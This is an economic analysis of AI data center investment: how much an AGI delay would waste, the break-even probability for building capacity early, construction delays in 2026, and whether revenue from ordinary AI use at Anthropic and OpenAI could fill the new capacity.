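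| Delay | Chips | Buildings and equipment | Power | Total wasted | Total if half the capacity is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16.3% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 18.4% | 9.2% |
| 3 years | 48.8% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 55.1% | 27.5% |
| 5 years | 65.0% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 75.5% | 37.8% |
| 10 years | 65.0% | 18.7% | 2.3% | 86.0% | 43.0% |
| 15 years | 65.0% | 28.0% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 48.3% |

Most of the loss comes early: 73 percent of the outlay is wasted in the first four years of delay, and only another 23 percentage points in the next eleven. For a site built for AGI in 2028, the waste is 88 percent if AGI comes in 2039 and 100 percent if it comes in 2065, so it makes little difference to the owner which end of the panel's range is right.

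All of these totals assume that nothing else uses the capacity before AGI arrives. This is the model's weakest assumption, because sales of ordinary AI could fill some or all of that capacity. Multiplying each total by the average share of capacity that is unused during the delay corrects for this. If ordinary customers use 70 percent of the capacity, a three-year delay wastes about 17 percent of the outlay instead of 55, and a fifteen-year delay wastes 29 percent. For delays longer than about four years, the result depends much more on the unused share than on when AGI arrives.

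The chips' working life matters almost as much for short delays. A three-year delay wastes 34 percent of the outlay if chips last seven years and 71 percent if they last three. The model's estimate of the loss on power plants is probably too high, since an idle turbine wears out more slowly than a running one.

It understates the loss for an owner who keeps an idle site ready for AGI, because that owner has to buy new chips every four years. Over fifteen years, at constant prices, the owner would waste about 275 percent of the original outlay. An owner who sees that AGI will be late can stop buying chips and leave the building empty, which is one reason a long delay need not cost much more than a medium one.

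In Amodei's scenario, where customers come one to five years after the capability, *d* should run until those customers start paying. If AGI arrives on time but they take five years to start paying, an otherwise empty site loses as much as it would if AGI were five years late.

### Patel and Dean's "AI winter"

The model covers one site, built once, whereas Patel and Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* charts what might happen to all AI investment up to 2040. In their "AI winter" scenario, investment growth crashes around 2029 and settles at 5 percent a year from 2032. In their "explosive growth" scenario, automation feeds back into the economy until it grows by 30 percent in 2035. The leading company adds a gigawatt of capacity a week in 2036, when AI worldwide uses twice as much electricity as the United States now generates.

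Patel and Dean admit that they more or less invented the numbers to see what would follow. They also assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper and more efficient, though a little more slowly than in the past. The scenarios are therefore useful for comparison but of little use as forecasts.

AI investment continues even in the winter. Growing at 5 percent a year, it is almost 50 percent larger in 2040 than in 2032. The losses are on what companies bought just before the crash, when they expected demand to keep multiplying. Patel and Dean give chips a three-year life, so those bought in 2029 would be worthless by 2032, when steady growth begins. Buildings from 2029 would still have most of their useful lives left, and investors could gradually refill them with chips.

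A delay in AGI would not necessarily cause an AI winter. If sales of ordinary AI keep growing, investors may be content to wait. A winter could also delay AGI, since companies would have less money for the computing and experiments that might produce it.

### Late buildings and power in 2026

Many data centers due in 2026 will be late, but the best-known figure overstates the delays. In February the data company Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due that year would be late. Latitude Media (2026) reported that developers had planned at least 16 GW worldwide for 2026, nearly triple what they built in 2025, and that only 5 GW was under construction. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit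 by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports Sightline's finding that 26 percent of 110 projects were late in 2025 and another 10 percent quietly changed their dates.

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same range in July from another firm, Currence. Currence's figures of 16, 5 and 11 GW are also the same as Sightline's from five months earlier, so its estimate is probably Sightline's repeated and should not count as a second one.

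*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, rejects that figure and reports that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis argues that many of the missing gigawatts were never real. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the land. In April, Texas's grid operator had requests to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data center requests there to be phantom demand.

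Knuhtsen and colleagues also point out that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent for data centers hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. This doesn't prove that developers are on time, because SemiAnalysis had never believed many of their dates, and its forecast could stay the same when developers missed them. SemiAnalysis also sells the forecast to investors.

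Two estimates suggest that about 60 percent of serious projects open on time. Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent of the capacity due in the next year to open on schedule, compared with 72 percent of data centers historically. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, judged about 40 percent of sites to be at risk of opening more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies building them denied it.

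Delays of several months are common even at sites that get built. In New Jersey, a developer promised the cloud company Nebius its first 50 MW in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that delivery took ten or eleven months, which was still fast for the industry. A Stargate campus in New Mexico may face a longer delay because it needs a new gas pipeline, which the state refused to let cross public land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. In June, Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029.

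Construction delays have already put developers' contracts at risk. At least 47 large American projects were late, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic could reportedly cancel a $45 billion agreement with the British developer Nscale if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia data center or delivers it late.

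More delays are likely among projects that are still mostly plans. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that developers are still looking for power for about 600 GW of proposed American projects and have signed agreements with utilities for 183 GW. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Orennia sees new risk to 191 GW of planned capacity after the November midterm elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

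If AGI is also late, some of these holdups will save money. In the model above, a finished site that sits without chips for three years loses only 6 percent of its planned cost, compared with 55 percent for a site full of idle chips. A project that is announced but never started loses almost nothing, so the hundreds of gigawatts that developers have announced are a poor measure of how much money could be wasted if AGI is late.

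## The argument that building too much is the cheaper mistake

An AI company can know that a three-year delay would waste more than half the cost of an idle data center and still decide to build for an early date. The argument for doing so has three premises: AGI has a substantial chance of coming early; a company short of capacity when AGI arrives would lose far more than idle capacity costs; and if AGI comes late, the owner can use the capacity for something else.

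### Who makes the argument

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, relied on the second and third premises in July 2024, when analysts asked whether Google might build too much. Fierce Network's *Is Google investing too much in data centers for AI?* quotes him as saying that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and he added that Google could use any surplus elsewhere in its business. Alphabet had just spent $13.2 billion on capital projects in one quarter. By June 2026 it had contracted for $811 billion of future spending, and a surplus on that scale would be much harder to absorb.

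Pichai gave no date for AGI, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, based his argument on when superintelligence might arrive. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, reports him saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be out of position on the most important technology in history.

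Zuckerberg has since said that Meta committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him the investment would pay off, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). His chief AI officer said the payoff was not at all clear, and his finance chief kept warning about the cost of failure. The larger figure equals about ten months of Meta's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta had $784 million in cash left after its investments, 91 percent less than a year earlier.

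Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, summarized this argument in October 2026: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). The investment bank Jefferies was warning at the time that the boom would most likely end in massive destruction of American capital (Shontell 2026, *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*).

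Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. In *Situational Awareness* he compared building AI clusters in the Middle East to America's dependence on the region's oil in the 1970s. He also expected that having the most computing power would still matter after AGI arrived, so a country that started with too little might stay behind. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg warned in August 2026 that delaying American models by even a month could endanger American leadership, because leads can last only weeks. But if a country can lose its lead that quickly, it may also be able to regain it within a month.

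*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes both risks but does not rank them. It concludes that it is difficult to tell whether there will be overbuilding, which could set off financial stress, or shortages, which could send users to competitors, including Chinese ones.

### The break-even probability

A short formula shows what the argument needs. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes early. A company that builds loses *C* if AGI is late, because some capacity sits idle. A company that waits loses *S* if AGI is early, because it is short. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C* from building and *p* × *S* from waiting, so building is better when:

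*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S*)

If building too little would cost as much as building too much (*S* equals *C*), the argument for building more works only if early AGI is more likely than not. If *S* is nine times *C*, a probability above 10 percent is enough. Zuckerberg put *C* at a couple of hundred billion dollars but gave no figure for *S*. If *C* is $200 billion and early AGI has a 20 percent chance, his argument works only if building too little would cost Meta more than $800 billion. At 5 percent, it would have to cost more than $3.8 trillion.

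For a single gigawatt, a three-year delay in AGI wastes about $24 billion if the site is otherwise idle, or about $7 billion if ordinary customers use 70 percent of it. The estimate of *S* uses Amodei's typical AI company, which takes in $3 for every dollar of computing it uses to serve customers. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data center that costs about $8.5 billion a year would bring in $25.5 billion a year and leave $17 billion in profit. A company that waited for AGI and then needed two years to build would miss $34 billion in profit.

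| Loss from being short, per gigawatt | Break-even probability if the site is otherwise idle | Break-even probability if ordinary customers use 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | 74% | 45% |
| $34 billion | 41% | 17% |
| $100 billion | 19% | 7% |
| $500 billion | 5% | 1% |

People who agree with the AI Futures Project would probably build at $34 billion, since its forecasts give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would not, because that expert's forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a much lower chance within the life of today's chips.

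The $34 billion is an average, and *S* falls with each gigawatt a company adds, because the company serves its best-paying customers first. Building five gigawatts for early AGI can therefore be the right decision even if adding five more would be a mistake. The formula also counts a $200 billion loss as twice as bad as a $100 billion loss. If the larger loss would bankrupt the company, *C* must also include all the later profits it would forfeit, which is why Amodei buys less computing than Anthropic's growth rate suggests.

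The value of *S* also depends on whose losses count. Suppose an American company has too little capacity and three quarters of the profit it misses goes to other American companies. The country then loses $8.5 billion instead of $34 billion, and the break-even probability for an idle site rises from 41 to 74 percent. If the customers go to Chinese companies and never come back, or if the United States loses a military advantage because of the shortage, the country could lose far more than $34 billion. The $500 billion row is only an illustration of how much a larger loss would change the break-even probability.

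For the world as a whole, one company's or country's gain cancels another's loss. The world's loss from building too little computing is therefore the work that AI would have done with enough of it.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world

Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, calculates how much the world should invest in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. As developers train AI with more effective compute, it can do a larger share of all work tasks. The computing reserved for inference then runs "digital workers" that produce goods and services alongside people and machines, and the economy reinvests part of the output.

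In the model, a planner chooses each year's investment to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computing it will take to automate each share of tasks, and enough computing eventually automates all of them. Expanding the supply of computing quickly costs extra. The model leaves out competition between companies, shortages of training data and the need for robots to do physical work.

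In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that, with the standard settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The figure is so high because employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labor, and the planner will spend a great deal to have AI do that work sooner.

Potlogea and Ho also tried a less confident planner, who sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. As computing grows, the planner learns whether progress is stalling and adjusts. When this planner also underestimates the benefits of research, investment falls to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. Most of the fall comes from doubt about full automation, because underestimating research has barely any effect alone. The lower figure is still about twenty times what the largest technology companies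 were expected to spend in 2026.

This is weaker support for building early than it seems. The planner's bad outcome is a permanent stall, while AGI in 2045 would be a long delay. AI that does 30 percent of the world's work is also far from a failure, since economic growth in the standard simulation may already exceed 20 percent a year at that point. A harder test would assume a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years and modest AI revenue until then, but Potlogea and Ho report no such case.

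Potlogea and Ho also doubt some of their own results. With its standard settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027. They call this extremely unlikely, and it astonished the economists who reviewed the model in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They cannot fully explain why real investment is so far below $25 trillion, and they say investors may see something the model leaves out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, advised against treating its outputs as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

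### The probability implied by spending

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, questioned the first premise in 2025. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he imagined two probabilities of AGI, one implied by how much companies spend on data centers and the other by what researchers conclude from the evidence. Cahn thought the two were moving apart. Companies were talking about 100 or even 250 GW of new power for AI, while the researcher Andrej Karpathy expected "a decade of agents" and OpenAI's GPT-5 had improved only incrementally on earlier models. Cahn concluded that only AGI could justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade.

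Cahn did not calculate either probability, and the market's is hard to infer from spending. If a company builds a site that would sit idle without AGI, we can infer only that it thinks *p* is above the break-even probability, *C*/(*C* + *S*). That threshold is 41 percent if the company expects to lose $34 billion by having too little capacity, but 5 percent if it expects to lose $500 billion. The company may also expect ordinary customers to fill the site. Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were building mainly to sell the AI they already had. A company can therefore spend heavily while sharing a researcher's doubts about early AGI, although it may still be wrong about *S*.

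The forecasts have also changed since Cahn wrote. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in 2025 but has since brought them sharply forward. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing had all shifted toward earlier dates over five years. They judged that the later dates some forecasters announced in late 2025 did not reverse the trend.

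This answers Cahn only in part. Spending has also risen, so the two probabilities may be as far apart as before, and the forecasting panel's median date is still decades away. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific years as weak evidence because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. They treat investment as a sign that the industry believes in rapid progress, but using that belief to justify the investment would be circular.

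### How much of the loss is another company's gain

Today's market supports the second premise, at least for a single company. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. It estimates that a leading company that stopped releasing new models would lose about 87 percent of its share of revenue within a year. A company short of computing would release models more slowly rather than stop, and customers with long contracts would take longer to leave, but the company could still lose a lot.

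The same data suggest that the loss need not last. When a new release puts a company ahead of the other leading developers, its lead in capability shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year. A company that falls behind because it lacks computing power could therefore catch up once it has more. AGI might break this pattern if the first company to have it could use it to speed up its own research and keep pulling ahead. Much of the case for a very large *S* depends on that possibility.

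Competition may also lead companies to build more than the world needs, even if each has calculated its own *S* correctly. Each company counts the customers it would take from rivals as a reason to build, although winning them benefits the world much less than it benefits the company. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes the related point that when large cloud companies spend to avoid losing customers, the spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return.

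Zhang and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that companies invest less in better models than would be best for society. Improving a model takes profit from rivals, but it also gives buyers benefits they do not pay for, and the profit taken is only about three quarters as large as those benefits. The ratio stays below one across the range of prices and profit margins they consider plausible. However, their estimate is for better models, and an extra data center that serves the same models gives buyers less that is new.

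Whether rivals have spare capacity also matters. If AGI arrived and every company were short of computing capacity, an extra gigawatt would serve people nobody else could serve, and very little of its revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals. If rivals had idle chips, most of that revenue would have gone to them without the extra gigawatt.

A risk that all AI companies share could also lower the world's *S*. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners take account of misbehavior by their own AI systems but ignore how their investment affects this shared risk, so extra AI capacity returns less to society than to its owner. GATE leaves this risk out, which makes its planner more willing to build.

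### Other uses and smaller steps

The third premise holds better for some owners than for others. Google can move surplus chips to its search engine, video service or cloud customers. A developer whose only tenant is one AI company has fewer choices. If many companies overbuild for the same date, they will all look for other uses at once. In November 2025 Pichai, who had called Google's infrastructure widely useful, acknowledged "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and said no company would be immune if it collapsed (eWeek, *Sundar Pichai Discusses AI Bubble Dangers*, 2025). Cahn considers it tenuous at best to stockpile computing for later, because the chips lose value before they are used.

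Sarma and colleagues discuss a version of the argument that avoids this problem. If a government prepares in the 2020s for AI that does not arrive until 2050, it still has the experts and testing facilities it paid for. They also recommend steady support for computing infrastructure regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting is costly. But they warn that people can use the supposed asymmetry to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, and that money spent on a speculative future cannot go to present needs.

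A company could also finish the building and its power supply but wait to buy chips. A three-year delay would then waste about $2.8 billion per gigawatt instead of $24 billion. If AGI came early, installing the chips would take about five months, compared with two years to build from scratch, which would save about $27 billion of the $34 billion loss from having built nothing. On those figures, preparing the site is worthwhile if the chance of early AGI is above about 9 percent, compared with 41 percent for a complete site that would sit idle if AGI came late. This plan depends on buying the chips quickly when other AI companies would want them too.

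## Whether ordinary AI use would fill the data centers

If AGI comes late, the amount of money wasted depends largely on ordinary AI demand. That means all use, paid or free, of AI systems short of AGI, including steadily improved versions of today's systems.

### Where ordinary demand ends

Ordinary demand could grow far beyond its present size without AGI. Suppose a coding agent can do a programmer's full day of work, such as adding a feature, but can't run a project, which requires working out what customers need, dividing months of work among a team, and noticing when the plan is wrong. Use of this agent would count as ordinary demand however much money it earned. So would use of an agent that ran software projects well but could do no other skilled work.

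Whether an agent's work counts as ordinary demand also depends on who is using the agent. A bank that pays for a day of its work adds to ordinary demand, but an AI company that has the same agent run experiments for its next model is doing research, and its research spending depends on what it hopes that model will be.

### Revenue, users and rents in late 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to a securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is a ninefold rise in ten months, a faster pace than the tenfold annual growth Amodei described in February.

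Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the previous quarter, when it had grown 144 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The filing with the October figure also includes a warning that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

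OpenAI's revenue is growing but is behind the company's own plan. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. It ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook for the quarter (The News International, *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Its adjusted losses also widened (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

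Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year. This total leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Meta and others earn from AI, much of it through advertising and cloud services, but it includes some money from companies that are themselves competing to build AGI. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel mentions a rumor that Meta once accounted for as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business.

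The number of users is a poor guide to how much capacity they need. If a short chatbot exchange uses 0.6 watt-hours, a billion people having ten exchanges each day would use 6 gigawatt-hours a day. That is an average draw of 0.25 GW, about a fifth of the Abilene data center's capacity. To fill many more sites, AI companies need customers who run agents for hours at a time, and most of those are businesses. InterCapital estimates that businesses provide about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue, while OpenAI relies mainly on consumers.

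Anthropic is currently short of chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter because demand had exceeded its long-term capacity. Nolan reports that this computing costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and that Anthropic attributes a $567 million operating loss mainly to this expense. Two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them in 2027 with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic has not committed to these prices for long.

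Rents also suggest a shortage. Dylan Patel puts the usual cost of computing at $10 to $15 million per megawatt per year, but SpaceX, which had built capacity without first finding a tenant, has rented some out at $25 to $40 million. Those rents reflect what a buyer will pay for chips that are ready now. They are less useful as a guide to what a site opening in 2029 will earn, and Patel expects most capacity to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

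There are some signs of weaker demand too, including OpenAI's missed target. Anthropic also told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

### How much of the capacity serves customers

AI companies use most of their computing to develop models. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to an estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Dylan Patel similarly says a leading AI company uses 40 percent of its computing for inference, 10 percent for developing the models it will release, and 50 percent for research, in which staff test new designs and mixes of data. He also says the main training stage of Anthropic's Mythos model used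 less than 200 MW for about two months, although the company had gigawatts available.

Serving customers is very profitable before counting the cost of research. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's revenue for the half year was $16.3 billion. A third of the computing bill is just under $3 billion, so each dollar of computing for customers brought in at least $5.40, compared with $3 for Amodei's typical AI company. At $5.40, a company that has to wait two years for a gigawatt misses about $75 billion in profit instead of $34 billion, and the break-even probability for building a site that might sit idle falls from 41 percent to about 24 percent. This assumes that the company could sell the extra computing to customers who pay as well as its current ones.

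Research spending depends much more on expectations about AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that stopped believing in that plan would have less reason to use half its computing power for research.

AI companies would still have to develop new models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some training is therefore a running cost of ordinary AI, much as designing new cars is for a carmaker. If everyone came to expect AGI in 2045 and companies kept all their inference and development but only half their research, they would need 75 percent of the capacity they have now. With no research at all, they would need 50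 percent. A company would find it hard to make that cut alone, because its customers would soon leave for rivals with newer models.

Dylan Patel expects inference's share of compute to fall, which he says is contrary to the standard view. He argues that as models improve, companies will find it more profitable to use an extra megawatt to pursue AGI than to serve customers. If he is right, data centers will depend more on hopes for AGI each year, even as revenue rises.

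Shifting servers from research to serving customers would also reduce electricity use. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80 percent of maximum power and inference servers at 20 percent. When 60 percent of servers do training and research, the average is therefore 56 percent of maximum power. If that share fell to 40 percent, the average would be 44 percent, and the same servers would use about a fifth less electricity.

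### What a gigawatt has to earn

The middle of Dylan Patel's range, $12.5 billion a year, is a reasonable figure for the rent on one gigawatt. An AI company's revenue also has to cover staff, sales and other costs. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue, calculated from the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so a company can stay in business while spending roughly this share. At that share, it needs about $23 billion a year in revenue for each gigawatt ($12.5 billion divided by 0.55), counting the chips it uses for research.

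The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, covers the rent on 10.5 GW of computing, or all the costs that go with 5.7 GW. Patel expects each company to have more than 5 GW at the end of 2026, so their revenue would pay the rent on that computing but not much else. If each has 5 GW, Anthropic earns about $16 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI about $10 billion. OpenAI's figure is at the bottom of the range of rents, which helps explain its losses.

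The $12.5 billion may be somewhat high for companies with long contracts. Patel says Anthropic began the year with just under 2 GW and has been adding more each month, so its bill of $8.9 billion for half a year works out to less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

The table below shows how many gigawatts the two companies' customers could pay for at different rates of revenue growth, starting from $131 billion at the end of 2026. The lower number in each range assumes that revenue has to cover all costs, and the higher number assumes that it only has to cover rent.

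| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue at end of 2028 | Capacity supported | Revenue at end of 2030 | Capacity supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $205 billion | 9–16 GW | $320 billion | 14–26 GW |
| 50% | $295 billion | 13–24 GW | $663 billion | 29–53 GW |
| 100% | $524 billion | 23–42 GW | $2.1 trillion | 91–168 GW |
| 200% | $1.2 trillion | 51–94 GW | $10.6 trillion | 461–849 GW |

Patel expects the world to add 50 GW of AI capacity in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will take 40 to 50 percent of the 2027 additions. If they take half in 2028 as well, they will have about 67 GW by the end of that year. To pay for it, their revenue would have to multiply by 2.5 to 3.4 each year. Both companies grew faster than that in the third quarter, at a pace that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. If revenue only doubled each year, though, it would pay for only 23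 to 42 GW, and the other 25 GW or more would depend on investors' willingness to keep waiting for a return.

Few companies have ever doubled revenue on this scale, so even the 100 percent row would be hard for ordinary AI to reach. The 200 percent row reaches $10.6 trillion by 2030, about a fifth of all the wages employers pay worldwide, which would hardly be ordinary AI use.

Patel agrees with an estimate that worldwide capacity will exceed 200 GW at the end of 2028. He expects another 90 to 100 GW in 2029, and a similar addition in 2030 would bring the total to about 400 GW. Rent alone would be $2.5 trillion a year in 2028 and $5 trillion in 2030. Revenue from search engines, advertising and cloud services would cover part of this, so these totals are not directly comparable with the $131 billion. Patel's count also seems broader than Epoch AI's. His additions imply about 80 GW at the end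 of 2026, while Epoch AI's 15.7 GW implies about 36 GW if it is still 44 percent of the world's total.

Anthropic's actual commitments look more manageable. It has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of the cost to fall before the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. For that to be 55 percent of its revenue, Anthropic would need to average $197 billion a year, 2.4 times its October rate of $81 billion. But if revenue stayed at the October rate, the commitments alone would exceed it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

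A data center can also be full and still lose money. Once it is built, the owner loses less by running it than by shutting it down, as long as the price covers electricity, staff and upkeep. Electricity is only about 7 percent of the full yearly cost, so if AGI is late and rents collapse, the owner will cut prices long before switching the chips off. Most finished sites would probably find users and keep drawing power, but earn far less than their builders expected.

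### Forecasts that leave AGI out

CSIS published three scenarios in early 2025, each based on an earlier boom. If AI follows the personal computer, investment grows quickly until 2028 and then fades, and AI transforms software and media but changes most of the economy only modestly. The dot-com scenario had investment fading in 2025, which did not happen. In the highest scenario, growth lasts eight years or more, and generative AI's power demand in the United States rises from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030.

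CSIS modeled its highest scenario, 84 GW, on the spread of electricity, steel and the combustion engine after 1870. The scenarios don't mention AGI, but AI that changed the economy that much would count as transformative AI, so the 84 GW is not a forecast of demand from ordinary AI use. The personal computer scenario is closer to what demand would look like if AGI came late.

For the highest scenario, CSIS put interest and depreciation at $430 billion a year in 2030. It calculated that AI could cover this by making American software engineers, whose wages will total more than $1 trillion a year, 42 percent more productive. Alternatively, a fifth of people in the developed world could pay $160 a month. CSIS's figure is only about $5 billion a year per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's $8.5 billion, the same 84 GW would cost about $714 billion a year, and the engineers would have to become about 70 percent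 more productive. A coding agent that did a full day's work might achieve that, provided its makers could charge for most of the benefit, but Dylan Patel thinks users keep most of it.

An older forecast from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which CSIS quotes, projects that demand from all American data centers will rise from about 40 GW in 2024 to between 74 and 132 GW in 2028. These figures must refer to capacity, because average use in 2024 was only about 22 GW. The comparable figure in Smith and colleagues' newer forecast is therefore the 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, not the 74 GW of average use. That 148 GW is above the top of the older range for 2028.

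High and low forecasts differ mainly in how long they assume investment will keep growing. Technical assumptions, such as how long chips last, matter less. Because Smith and colleagues extend current trends, part of their forecast reflects spending by people who expect AGI soon. The published range does not allow for market reversals, so electricity use could fall well below it if investors stopped expecting early AGI.

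### Cheaper models and the extra use they bring

New chips and better software reduce the computing and electricity each task needs. Dylan Patel says the chips companies are installing now do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If AI use stayed flat, it would soon require only a fraction of today's data centers. But lower prices also increase use, an effect economists call rebound.

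Which effect is stronger depends on how much customers respond to price. Suppose chips and software become *g* times as efficient, prices fall in proportion, and each 1 percent fall in price raises use by about *e* percent. Use then grows by a factor of *g*<sup>*e*</sup>, while the power needed for each task falls by a factor of *g*, so total power changes by a factor of:

*g*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

With a fourfold gain in efficiency, power use doubles if *e* is 1.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and halves if *e* is 0.5. Revenue changes by the same factor, because the price of each task falls as much as the power it needs.

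Nobody can estimate *e* from current sales. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by $600 million, so extra use must have added about $6 billion. But Anthropic also released new models in that period, and many customers were buying something that hadn't been available before.

Events since early 2025 suggest a strong rebound. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best at a small fraction of the computing cost, and some commentators concluded that large data centers were unnecessary. CSIS noted that companies were not cutting their plans and predicted that people would find more uses for AI as it got cheaper. Capital spending then nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, which supports the prediction, although companies also spent more because they hoped to build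 AGI.

How much ordinary AI use grows depends largely on why AGI is late. If models keep improving but the last abilities needed for AGI prove hard to build, customers will find new tasks for AI each year, so growth won't have to come from price cuts alone. If models stop improving, only lower prices can increase use. AI companies will find it harder to charge more than their rivals, and demand for the tasks AI can already do will eventually level off.

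New capacity is also harder to fill than it looks when measured in gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt. If the world goes from 80 GW in 2026 to 200 GW in 2028, and the added chips do four times as much per watt as the existing ones, total computing capacity rises sevenfold. To use all of it, customers and researchers would have to find seven times as much work for AI within two years.

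### Airlines or a lasting shortage

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and longtime critic of the AI boom, argued in June that AI companies will end up like airlines (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He says they all build nearly the same product, so they have to compete on price while paying outside suppliers for expensive equipment. More American companies are turning to cheap Chinese models, and Microsoft was considering one for its office assistant. Marcus disagrees with optimists who compare data centers to railroads, which stayed useful after their builders went bankrupt. He says most chips lose value as better ones come out.

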